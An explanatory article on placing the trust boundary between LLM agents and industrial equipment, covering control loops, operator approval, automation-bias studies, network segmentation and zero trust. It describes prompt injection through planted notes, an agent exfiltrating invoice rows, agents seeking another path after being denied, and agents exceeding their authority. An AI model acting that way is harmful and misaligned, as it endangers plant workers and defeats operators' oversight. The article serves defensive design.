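# Where to place the trust boundary between an AI agent and industrial equipment

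## What lies between an AI agent's decision and the equipment?

Factories, refineries, power stations and waterworks run on operational technology (OT), the hardware, software and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. A computer reads a pressure or temperature, compares it with a target, and opens a valve or starts a pump. Fixed programs have done this work for decades. AI agents, a more recent addition, are software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), to choose actions and start them through tools, which can be anything from a database query to a write command on an industrial controller. A plant's owner could let an agent summarise alarms for the operator, recommend actions, change controllers' targets, drive valves directly, or rewrite controllers' programs.

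These uses differ in how much checking takes place between the agent's output and a moving part. The trust boundary is the point where the checks end and any output that has got that far takes effect. Its position matters more in a plant than in an office. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that the logic in OT systems acts directly on the physical world, so a mistake can injure people, damage the environment or stop production.

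### From the operator's screen to the valve

A control system is built around a feedback loop. A sensor measures a property of the process, such as pressure. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, or target value, and computes a correction. An actuator (a valve, pump, heater or motor) applies the correction, the process responds, and the sensor measures again.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant to test LLM agents that respond to equipment faults. Its reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The liquid flows on to a distillation column, while the hydrogen gas leaves through a vent valve. The pressure rises when the vent releases less hydrogen than the reaction makes, and falls when it releases more. The controller adjusts only this valve to hold the pressure at the nominal 3.0 bar. The plant is hypothetical, with reaction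 rates adjusted so that the chemistry works in liquid at about 336 kelvin, and its pressure limits should not be used as a guide for a real reactor.

Once a minute the pressure controller works out a new valve command:

u = b + K·e + I

Here u is the command to the vent, b is the valve's usual opening, and e is the setpoint minus the measured pressure. K is a fixed gain, −0.10 per bar for this loop. I is a running sum of past errors, which removes any error the other terms leave. When the pressure rises above the setpoint, e becomes negative, K·e becomes positive, and the vent opens further. Errors smaller than 0.015 bar count as zero, so the valve does not respond to measurement noise.

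A command from a person starts further up, at the operator screen, which engineers call the human-machine interface. It shows the state of the process and its alarms, and operators and engineers use it to change setpoints and controller settings. Some actions on the screen, such as acknowledging an alarm, have no physical effect. Supervisory software runs behind the screen. It gathers data from many controllers and sends setpoints down to them. The controllers sit below this software. Many are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read sensors and command actuators in a fixed, repeated cycle. The basic control system consists of all the controllers that keep the process at its setpoints in normal operation.

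The safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It uses interlocks, which are fixed rules that force or forbid an equipment action when a stated condition holds. The simulated plant has eleven interlocks. Its safety logic is the last layer between the controllers and the actuators, and it can override any command sent to the actuators.

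Engineers often number these layers by the Purdue model, from level 0 (sensors and actuators) through level 1 (local controllers) and levels 2 and 3 (supervision of a unit or a whole site) to levels 4 and 5 (business networks). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, reports that LLMs typically worked at levels 4 and 5, while machine learning at levels 0 to 3 consisted mostly of narrower predictive models. An LLM-based agent that changes setpoints or drives valves therefore affects equipment several levels below where LLMs were typically used.

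The layers also run at different speeds. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes and describes nested loops, in which the result of a slower loop becomes the setpoint of a faster one. In the simulated plant, controllers update every minute, but the process takes much longer to respond. After a test change of setpoint, the fastest of the eight loops settled in 8 minutes, while the reactor pressure took 33 because the gas space takes time to fill or empty. An agent that needs half a minute to answer could easily set targets for this reactor, but it could not replace the controller in a loop that corrects itself every few milliseconds. CISA also notes that latency may cause AI systems to miss the strict timing requirements of OT, which matters more when they take an active part in control.

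### What it means to trust a component

In security engineering, a "trusted" component is one whose failure can defeat the protection, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. A trustworthy component is one that will not fail, and a plant can easily contain trusted components that are not trustworthy. If an agent writes setpoints and nothing checks them, the agent is a trusted component, however little anyone knows about its error rate. If the safety logic relies on a single vent to relieve pressure, that vent is also trusted, even if it is rusty.

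The trust boundary is the point past which a system acts on an input without further checking, so everything beyond it depends on every check made before it. Moving the boundary changes what the plant depends on. If a person approves each action, the plant depends on that person's attention and the accuracy of the screen. If a program does the checking, the plant depends on the program's rules and the measurements they use.

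A check does little if the agent can bypass it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes complete mediation among its design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." In a plant, this means that every route from the agent to the equipment must pass through the check. Setpoints travel through the supervisory software, but there are usually other routes. An engineering workstation can load a new program into a PLC, and many remote sites have a connection for diagnostics and repair. An agent with a login on the workstation could change how a vent behaves without sending a setpoint.

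Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, the periods when plant staff are most likely to open unusual routes. They also distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority might have changed in the meantime. In a plant, the process changes too. Approval for a higher pressure, given while the vent was sound, is unreliable an hour later if the vent has begun to stick.

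They also advised designers to refuse access by default and list what is allowed, because a mistake in such a list usually shows up as a refusal, which is safe and soon noticed. That reasoning works for files but fits industrial equipment less well, since refusing a command to a reactor with rising pressure leaves the pressure rising. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a validator can reject an intervention that would have helped. A check on a plant therefore also needs a fallback that sets in advance what the equipment does when a command is rejected or the agent fails.

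### Why an LLM's output counts as untrusted input

Engineers can trust conventional control software past the boundary because they can test it. An engineer can read the pressure controller's equation, try it on a range of pressures, and expect the same answer to the same measurements next year. LLMs are less predictable. CISA notes that their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. LLMs can also hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. The guidance concludes that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

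An AI agent can misjudge a fault without hallucinating. Several faults in the simulated plant look alike at first, including a restricted vent and a misreading pressure sensor. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, ranked a fault that was actually present first in 15 of 20 scenarios. A simple rule-based method did so in 14, so the result reflects the difficulty of the diagnosis at least as much as the model's ability. A stronger model would presumably do better, but it would still be inferring a cause from symptoms, and a command based on the wrong cause can still be well formed.

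Deliberate manipulation is a separate problem that a more capable model does not automatically remove. An agent reads text from many sources, such as alarm descriptions, maintenance notes and manuals, and an attacker who can write to one of them can plant an instruction there, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, and that current defences try to add one on top. The post describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In a plant, the person who writes a maintenance note may not be allowed to change a setpoint, even though the agent that reads the note is.

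The NCSC warned that defenders may never be able to stop prompt injection altogether and advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do, according to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025). *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly treats the LLM as an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs need validation before anything executes them. The survey also lists the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. These two claims are compatible because the system depends on nobody having tampered with the weights, but even untampered weights can produce a bad command.

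Treating an agent as "untrusted" is therefore a design decision, and it applies to good agents as well as bad ones. The designer assumes that the model may eventually produce any output it can express, and arranges the checks so that the plant survives any such output.

### One request on its way to the vent

When an agent connected to the simulated reactor asks to raise the pressure setpoint to 3.3 bar, an interface check first confirms that the message is well formed, that the pressure loop exists, and that the value lies within the permitted range of 2.5 to 3.4 bar. This request passes, but the check would return a request for 3.5 bar to the agent for correction. The interface only lets the agent change setpoints and the feed rate, start a standby pump, acknowledge alarms, request auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling, and request the reset of certain interlocks. The agent has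 no command for writing a valve position, retuning a controller, moving a safety limit or bypassing an interlock.

From here, Vyas and Mercangöz distinguish four stages, which describe the command to the vent valve rather than the agent's message. The stages are ordered by authority, so each later stage can alter what the earlier ones produced.

The first is the regulatory request, the controller's own output. While the measured pressure matches the 3.0 bar setpoint, the error is zero and the vent stays near its usual opening.

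At the second stage, supervisory arbitration, the software applies permitted requests from the operator or the agent. Here it changes the target from 3.0 bar to 3.3 at the agent's request. The agent specifies only this target, and the controller calculates the valve command from it. On the controller's next update the error is 0.3 bar and K·e is −0.10 × 0.3 = −0.03, so the command moves a few hundredths towards closed. The running sum lowers the command by slightly less than 0.002 more in the first minute, and by smaller amounts as the error shrinks.

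Protective arbitration is the third stage. The safety logic compares the pressure with its limits and, below 4.00 bar, lets the command through unchanged. At 4.00 bar an interlock stops the heating and commands both the vent and a separate blowdown valve fully open, regardless of the controller's output. The feed keeps flowing because the reaction absorbs heat and fresh feed helps cool the reactor. At 4.35 bar a second interlock also limits the feed to 40% and stops the plant. Both interlocks latch, so they stay active after the pressure drops, until someone requests a reset.

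The fourth stage is the plant input, which is what the valve physically does. A working vent closes slightly, hydrogen accumulates, and the pressure settles near 3.3 bar over roughly half an hour. Every stage has worked as designed, but the reactor now runs 0.7 bar below the first interlock instead of 1.0 bar below. Vyas and Mercangöz state that the permitted range limits what an agent may request but does not guarantee that the process will stay within safe limits afterwards.

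One of the simulated faults shows why the fourth stage should be treated separately. Over ten minutes, the vent valve degrades until it can open to only 20%. The pressure rises, and the controller commands more venting, with little effect. If the pressure reaches 4.00 bar, the interlock correctly commands the vent to open fully, and the command arrives intact, but the valve still opens to only 20%. Neither a check on the agent's output nor a better safety program could have prevented this, because the fault is in the valve itself. The rest of the protective action is still available. The heating is off, and the gas can also escape through the blowdown valve or a relief valve. When the researchers left the fault in place and nobody intervened, the interlock for high liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column stopped the plant almost three hours into the run.

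The request for 3.3 bar would pass the interface check on that day too, because the check only compares the requested pressure with two limits and does not include the valve's condition.

### Candidate positions for the boundary

A designer could put the trust boundary at several points along this path, alone or in combination:

- Human approval: the agent recommends, and nothing in the plant changes until a person decides to act.
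- A border in the network: the agent receives data from the plant but has no connection through which to send commands back.
- A gate at the setpoints: a program between agent and controller admits, changes or rejects each request by fixed rules.
- Runtime assurance inside the loop: the agent commands the actuators itself, and a simpler, trusted mechanism takes over while it can still keep the process safe.
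- An independent safety system: the agent may act on the basic control system, and the last check is an SIS that it cannot reach.

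## Is an agent safe if it only advises a human operator?

When a human operator must approve an agent's recommendations, the operator is the trust boundary. A wrong recommendation does no harm if the operator rejects it, so safety depends on how often operators accept recommendations they should refuse. There is little direct evidence from control-room operators working with LLM agents. In related experiments with students, office tasks and older kinds of automation, people usually accepted between a quarter and two-thirds of the wrong or harmful proposals, often when evidence against the proposals was visible or one click away.

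### Advisory and authoritative roles

An agent is advisory if its output changes nothing until a person or another system decides to act on it. It is authoritative if the plant carries out its output unless something stops it. A quick way to tell the two apart is to check what happens when nobody responds, because an advisory agent's output then has no effect.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, divide these roles more finely. ADMITBench is a framework for testing whether an action that an LLM recommends in a plant is acceptable, given the evidence, the procedures and the authority that the plant has granted. It has three levels of authority:

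| Level | What the model may do | Illustration for the simulated reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A0, advisory | Explain, prioritise, recommend checks, suggest escalation | "Pressure is rising. Check whether the vent is sticking." |
| A1, supervised | Propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, once the procedure's preconditions hold | "Lower the pressure setpoint to 2.8 bar. Approve?" |
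| A2, constrained autonomous | Propose actions from a fixed set of commands, inside set operating limits | A request for 2.8 bar that goes to automatic checks instead of a person |

A0 and A1 are advisory roles. A2 is authoritative, but safety checks and authority limits still apply to the model. A model's authority can shrink during an incident because the evidence worsens, conditions are abnormal or site policy requires it, but a model's stated need for more authority is not a reason to expand it. In one test case, a distillation column has a problem that the model has no authority to fix. The correct response is to escalate, and intervening directly fails the authority check, one of a series, even if the intervention would have worked.

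Misra and colleagues also score the diagnosis separately from the action. A model can correctly identify a loss of cooling and still recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow reading. An operator who has just confirmed the diagnosis may be less likely to question the recommended step.

The levels limit what an agent may propose, but they do not measure how strongly its output influences the operator. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that a person can remain responsible for a final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their framework captures such effects only partially and that plants need studies with operators.

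### Cases where the label misleads

An agent that ranks alarms stays within A0, since that level allows prioritising. Its role is advisory in that it sends no commands to the equipment, but it is close to authoritative over the operator's attention, because it determines what the operator reads first unless somebody re-sorts the list.

An agent that only advises can still be dangerous if it ranks an alarm too low or leaves it out, because the operator may then miss it. In *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flight task with 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events but failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. A plant could reduce this risk by keeping engineers' priorities for critical alarms fixed and letting the agent reorder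 only the rest.

An agent that drafts a procedure can also influence equipment, even though the draft itself moves nothing. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read live measurements from a reactor testbed and wrote guidance for its operators. The guidance included changes in steps of 5%, with holds of 30 seconds, and a decision point at a control rod position of 80%. Instructions this specific amount to corrective actions, which puts the agent at A1. If a plant adopts such a draft as a standing procedure, the draft's influence lasts much longer. Operators do not reconsider an approved procedure each time they follow it, so the trust boundary is at the review of the draft, where the reviewer in effect decides for every later shift.

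Some systems accept the agent's advice by default when a timer runs out. The agent's role in these systems is authoritative rather than advisory, whatever the supplier calls it. An operator who doesn't respond could be dealing with another alarm just as easily as agreeing with the advice.

A little evidence supports letting an agent act unless the operator vetoes the action. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which users of an aid that worked this way spent longer checking its diagnoses than users of an aid that only recommended actions. They also coped better when the automation failed completely. However, the veto had a fixed time limit, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and practice also affected the results. Letting unanswered proposals expire is the more cautious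 default if the plant can safely do without the action.

The remaining case is advice that another program executes. Suppose the agent writes a recommended setpoint of 3.3 bar to a database, and a scheduling program copies the number to the controller. No person approves the number, so the agent effectively controls the setpoint even though its own login cannot write to the plant. If the scheduling program can reject the number under its own rules, it is a check on the agent, and the trust boundary lies there. An installation can start executing advice automatically by accident, when somebody automates a tedious copying job, or deliberately, as Google did when it moved its data-centre cooling from AI recommendations to direct AI control.

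### What approval asks of the operator

An operator who approves each action is a trusted component. To work as a check, the operator needs time to decide, information that does not come from the agent, the skill to judge the proposal, the power to refuse it, and a workload that leaves some attention free.

The simulated reactor responds slowly enough for an operator to spend several minutes reviewing a request for 3.3 bar, but the fastest control loops run too quickly for anyone to approve individual commands.

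Giving the operator independent information takes more work. If the operator reads only the agent's statement on the approval screen that the vent is healthy and the pressure is steady, they are checking the agent's conclusion against the agent's own account. A plot of the vent commands might show the controller opening the vent a little further every hour to hold the same pressure, a sign that the vent may not be healthy.

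Operators lose skills they don't use, and CISA lists the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of depending on AI. An approval step can speed up this loss if the agent does all the diagnosing and the operator only clicks to approve.

An operator who can refuse may also be reluctant to do so. A refusal can reduce production that same day, while nobody sees the accident it prevented. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another path after a user denies them permission. In a plant, a refusal would therefore have to cover the effect, such as any increase in reactor pressure, because the agent might otherwise produce it with a different command.

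An agent will probably make most of its proposals during an upset, when the person entitled to approve them may be the busiest in the room. *NuHF Claw* (2026) presents an LLM-based assistant for nuclear control rooms that includes a model of how busy each operator is. In an emergency scenario, the model rated one operator at 100 out of 100 for mental workload, time pressure and effort, while two colleagues were at 20 for time pressure. These are estimates, not measurements of people, but such an uneven workload is plausible.

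### Experiments from before LLMs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Most of the evidence on it predates LLMs and comes from cockpits, hospitals and simulated control tasks.

The experiment closest to human approval in a plant dates from 2012. Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that kept a space capsule's oxygen, pressure and temperature within range. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause, order the right repair and control the affected subsystem by hand during the one-minute repair. They were divided into four groups of 14. The first group had no aid, the second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. In the fourth group, the aid carried out the actions itself once the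 student confirmed its diagnosis and plan, which is human approval in the sense used here.

The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly. Students who used them got nearly all of these right, compared with 91% for the unaided group. The aids then misdiagnosed one fault. Six of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of the 14 who also received a list of actions and five of the 14 who only had to confirm. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified the fault correctly. The experimenters had told everyone with an aid that it was imperfect and to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

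The small differences between the three aids could be due to chance. Students who had to carry out every step by hand followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who clicked to confirm. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the idea that advice becomes safe once the adviser cannot act.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so laziness does not explain most of the errors. As a group, the 18 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake, and Manzey and colleagues compare the effect to looking without seeing. If a plant logged which screens operators opened before approving, those 11 would appear to have checked carefully.

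Operators who have experienced an aid's failures in training may still follow its wrong diagnoses. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied 24 participants, some of whom experienced missed alarms during training while the rest were only told that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards, but were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75% in the earlier experiments of this series.

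### Newer control-room studies

Two more recent experiments used a simulated formaldehyde plant and advice from non-LLM AI systems. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) split 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups with increasing support. The best-supported group had an AI system that detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the steps to recover. In two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same alarm priorities and on-screen procedures but no AI.

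The AI advice helped least with the third fault, a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms, which is when an operator would most want help. The AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not do measurably better at keeping the reactor from overheating. Alarm prioritisation, which needs no AI, did reduce errors in this scenario compared with unsorted alarms.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eye movements of 47 participants in the same kind of plant. Those with AI support looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedure. They were faster, but the plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups. The abstract reports that situational awareness increased with AI, but the paper's comparison of questionnaire scores shows a decrease. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as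 optimal throughout, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to bad ones.

### Evidence with LLM advice and LLM agents

Unlike a diagnostic aid's one-line message, LLM advice comes with a fluent explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that this explanation makes the advice more credible, whether or not it is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools too, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that the strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

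*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest industrial study to this question. In it, 134 industrial decision-makers used either an LLM chat interface or a conventional dashboard to make three manufacturing decisions of increasing complexity. The chat interface lowered perceived workload, and it saved time on the easier tasks. Both advantages weakened as the tasks became harder, and neither interface was consistently more accurate. Participants used the interfaces to access data, not to run a process in real time, and the study did not measure how often they accepted wrong recommendations.

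The most useful numbers on human approval of an LLM agent's actions come from office work. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong. A request for a setpoint of 3.3 bar is hard to judge for the same reason when the vent is sticking, because the request doesn't include that fact.

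The volunteers worked in four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
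| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information cut the harmful approvals by more than half, but even with the best screen, people approved about one harmful request in four.

Yan (2026) found something similar in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 participants with no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually let through about 40% of those seven.

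Outside the laboratory, some people stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make its effect clear. An industrial operator has more training and more to lose than a typical software user, but could face the same stream of requests.

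### How many harmful approvals to expect

A short calculation shows what such error rates could mean for a plant. The expected number of harmful approvals per shift is

H = N × p × m

where N is the number of proposals per shift, p is the fraction of them that are harmful, and m is the fraction of harmful proposals that the operator fails to stop. Take 40 proposals a shift, of which 1 in 200 is harmful, and an operator who misses 30% of those. Then H = 40 × 1/200 × 0.30 = 0.06. Three shifts a day make 1,095 shifts a year, which gives about 66 harmful approvals.

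All of these inputs are assumptions. The number of proposals and the share that are harmful depend on the agent and the plant. The 30% is a round figure towards the lower end of the experimental results. The total would be about 94 a year with the 43% that Manzey and colleagues observed across their three aids (18 of 42 students), and about 53 with the 24.2% from the best approval screen in the office study. A harmful approval does not necessarily lead to an accident, because the interlocks and the rest of the safety system can still prevent one.

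On the same numbers, the operator's review is still useful, because it stops 153 of the 219 harmful proposals that would otherwise go through each year. Letting through fewer than one a year by review alone would mean catching more than 99.5% of harmful proposals, which is far above any rate in these experiments. The alternative is to improve the agent, but if the operator still misses 30%, fewer than 1 in about 13,000 of the agent's proposals would have to be harmful to meet the same target.

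The miss rate also depends on how often harmful proposals appear. With these figures, an operator sees one about every five shifts, after some 200 good ones. In the life-support experiment, 18 correct diagnoses in a row left many students unprepared for a wrong one. In the office study, half of the requests were harmful, which probably kept reviewers more alert than an operator who almost never sees a bad proposal. But experienced operators may well do better than students and volunteers, so the true miss rate could be above or below 30%.

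Careful review also takes time. Reviewers with a full log needed 38.6 seconds per decision, so 40 decisions would take about 26 minutes of a shift. An operator can manage that if the decisions are spread out, but much less easily if 20 of them arrive during one upset.

### The case for keeping a person

An operator often knows things that are missing from the agent's data. For example, a maintenance crew may be working next to the vent, or a gauge may have been unreliable since last week. Fixed rules are unlikely to cover every such fact, but an operator can act on one that nobody foresaw.

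Approval also makes a named person accountable for the decision. If that person had no realistic chance of spotting the problem, this is unfair, and the approval mainly determines who gets blamed.

Evidence suggests that operators keep their skills better when an agent only advises them than when it acts after one-click approval. When Manzey and colleagues took the aids away at the end of their experiment, students who had carried out the recommended actions by hand kept the oxygen level in range better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had acted for them after a click did slightly worse than at the start. Operators may therefore need to carry out some of the agent's recommendations themselves to remain able to take over.

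People with a fallible aid can still outperform people without one. Over all 19 faults, the aided students gave the right diagnosis about 98% of the time, compared with roughly 91% for the unaided group. The aid prevented many ordinary mistakes but introduced a few that unaided students would rarely have made. Its overall benefit depends on how much damage the new mistakes can do, and it could easily be worthwhile in a plant with a sound safety system.

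### Strengthening the check

In approval by consequence, the operator judges an outcome instead of a command. Hossain and colleagues' best-performing screen works this way. It quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action that will run, states the combined effect of that action and the relevant earlier steps, and links that statement to the recorded events behind it. A separate recorder supplies the facts, so the screen does not rely on the agent's description of its own work.

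For the reactor, such a screen might read: "This would leave the pressure 0.7 bar below the first interlock, instead of 1.0. The vent is already open further than usual." Most of the improvement in the experiment came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging the same facts around the consequence lowered harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points more, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it is uncertain whether the arrangement itself helps. The method also needs a way to work out the consequence. The researchers' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would get no warning of the violations it missed.

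Operators also need independent instruments so that they don't have to depend on the agent's account. Access to these instruments is not enough, since the 11 students who opened all the right readings still went wrong. It may matter more whether operators form their own judgement before they see the agent's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a 2026 article on overreliance, reports that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to do this. An operator could, for instance, record a suspected cause before the agent's diagnosis appears. This takes time, so it suits slow processes and consequential decisions better than routine requests.

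Asking the agent for its reasons can backfire. According to the same article, richer explanations can increase trust and overreliance even when they are incorrect, and under time pressure they can fix the operator's attention on the model's account of the problem. Reasons are more useful when each one points to something the operator can check. An operator who is told only "The vent is restricted" may simply accept it, but one who is told "The vent command has risen from 40% to 70% since 09:00 while the pressure has not fallen" can check the trend.

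If two operators must both approve a proposal, but they share a screen and read the same persuasive explanation, their errors are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, and each operator missed 30% of harmful proposals, both would miss only 9%, and the yearly total in the example would fall from about 66 to about 20. In another of her experiments, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a task where an aid gave six wrong instructions. Participants followed 3.25 of the six on average, and neither having a partner nor seeing the word "Verify" next to each instruction made a significant difference.

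That was a weak form of two-person control, since one student pressed all the buttons while the other also had arithmetic problems to solve. A plant could be stricter and require two people to examine the evidence separately and record their decisions before they confer. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes did help in Skitka's experiment. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

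Operators could also give each request more attention if they received fewer. Yan let some participants write standing rules that set whole categories of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 on average, but the participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the difficult decisions back to them one at a time. They let about 60% of the overreaching actions through, more than the participants who had no rules. A "never" rule would have blocked those actions without anyone having to notice a problem in the moment, but something other than the operator's attention would have to enforce it.

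## Should the agent be kept outside the control network?

A network border can enforce an absolute ban without anyone having to spot a bad request. If the agent receives a copy of the plant's data and no connection leads back, it cannot send a command to a valve, however wrong its reasoning. The agent can then only give advice. An owner who wants it to change setpoints has to open a path into the plant, and from then on the agent's permissions matter more than its location.

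### Levels, zones and the buffer network

Plants that follow the Purdue model usually let each level communicate only with its neighbours, so an infected office laptop has no direct connection to a PLC. To reach the PLC, an attacker has to take over several machines in turn.

The border between level 3 and the business networks above it matters most, because office computers are used for email and web browsing. Many plants put a buffer network there, called a demilitarised zone or level 3.5. It has a firewall on each side, and no connection may pass straight through both. Typically, the plant's historian, a database of past measurements, sends its contents to a second historian in the buffer network, and office staff query that copy. Someone who breaks into the office network might corrupt the copy, but would still have to take over a server and get past another firewall to reach control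 equipment. An agent that only needs measurements can use the same copy.

ISA/IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements. Zones are connected by conduits, which are groups of communication channels. For each conduit, the designer lists which machines may communicate and how, and blocks everything else. In the simulated reactor, the basic control system could form one zone, the safety logic another and the agent a third. If the agent's only conduit leads to the supervisory software, an attacker who takes over the agent cannot contact the safety logic directly, but might still reach it through the supervisory software if that software has a conduit to it.

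### One-way transfer

A data diode fixes the direction of traffic in hardware, whereas a firewall depends on rules that somebody can get wrong. In a common design, a single optical fibre runs from a transmitter on the plant side to a receiver outside. The outside end has no transmitter, so data can't travel back along that fibre even if software fails or someone steals a password.

Most network protocols rely on the receiver to confirm what has arrived. Over a one-way link it can't, so software on the plant side has to supply the confirmations, and the sender often repeats data in case some was lost. The agent also cannot request a measurement that the plant does not already export. If the export includes the reactor's pressure but not the vent command, the agent has little chance of recognising a sticking vent until an engineer adds the command.

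A data diode protects only its own link. Commands can still enter through a supplier's remote-access connection or on a USB stick, and an operator can still type in a bad setpoint that the agent recommended. The diode also doesn't keep plant data confidential, since data can still flow out through it.

Some plants approximate a diode with a firewall rule that lets only machines inside the plant start connections, but replies can still come back over those connections. If a program inside the plant fetched the agent's recommended pressure this way and wrote it to the reactor's controller, the agent would be setting the pressure while the firewall's log showed only outgoing connections. An owner who wants a return path should at least build it openly and check what comes through it, as the process-industry association NAMUR has proposed.

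### The joint guidance of December 2025

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and their partners published guidance that gives examples of established and potential uses of AI below a plant's business networks. Some modern PLCs run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. At level 2, predictive models monitor equipment for early signs of trouble, and at level 3 they forecast maintenance needs and support operators' decisions. LLMs are typically used at higher levels, but the agencies do not forbid them at these levels.

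They prefer that the plant push data or summaries out rather than give the AI system persistent access to the plant. Where the data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging buffer. Otherwise, an attacker could use the AI system as a permanent route into the plant. The word "persistent" leaves room for a connection that the plant opens for one task and then closes.

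The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, for reasons of safety and latency. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI updates control logic, owners can have a person step in at a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state. The plant should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance sets no figure, though, for how much unattended control is too much. A human in the loop is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people in experiments often approved bad proposals.

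The document imposes no requirements, and its disclaimer describes all actions taken under it as voluntary. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that a coalition has urged CISA to issue a binding directive on OT security. The directive would apply only to federal agencies, and government auditors say these agencies have not yet carried out the OT security steps already required of them.

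### What zero trust adds

Zero trust is a security approach that gives requests no extra trust for coming from inside the network. The system checks who is asking, in what context and at what risk, and its designers assume an intruder is already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, adapts this approach to industrial equipment. The guide is mainly for US government organisations and uses "agent" to mean monitoring software, so applying it to AI agents is an extension of the guidance.

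The guide still treats segmentation, the division of a network into separate parts, as often the primary line of defence in OT, but says it is not enough on its own. People can bridge an isolated network, misconfigure a virtual one or write access rules that allow too much. The guide therefore advises owners to enforce segmentation as a policy, keep validating it, and add finer divisions inside each zone, which can go down to read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. An agent at the reactor could then read every pressure and temperature but write only one setpoint.

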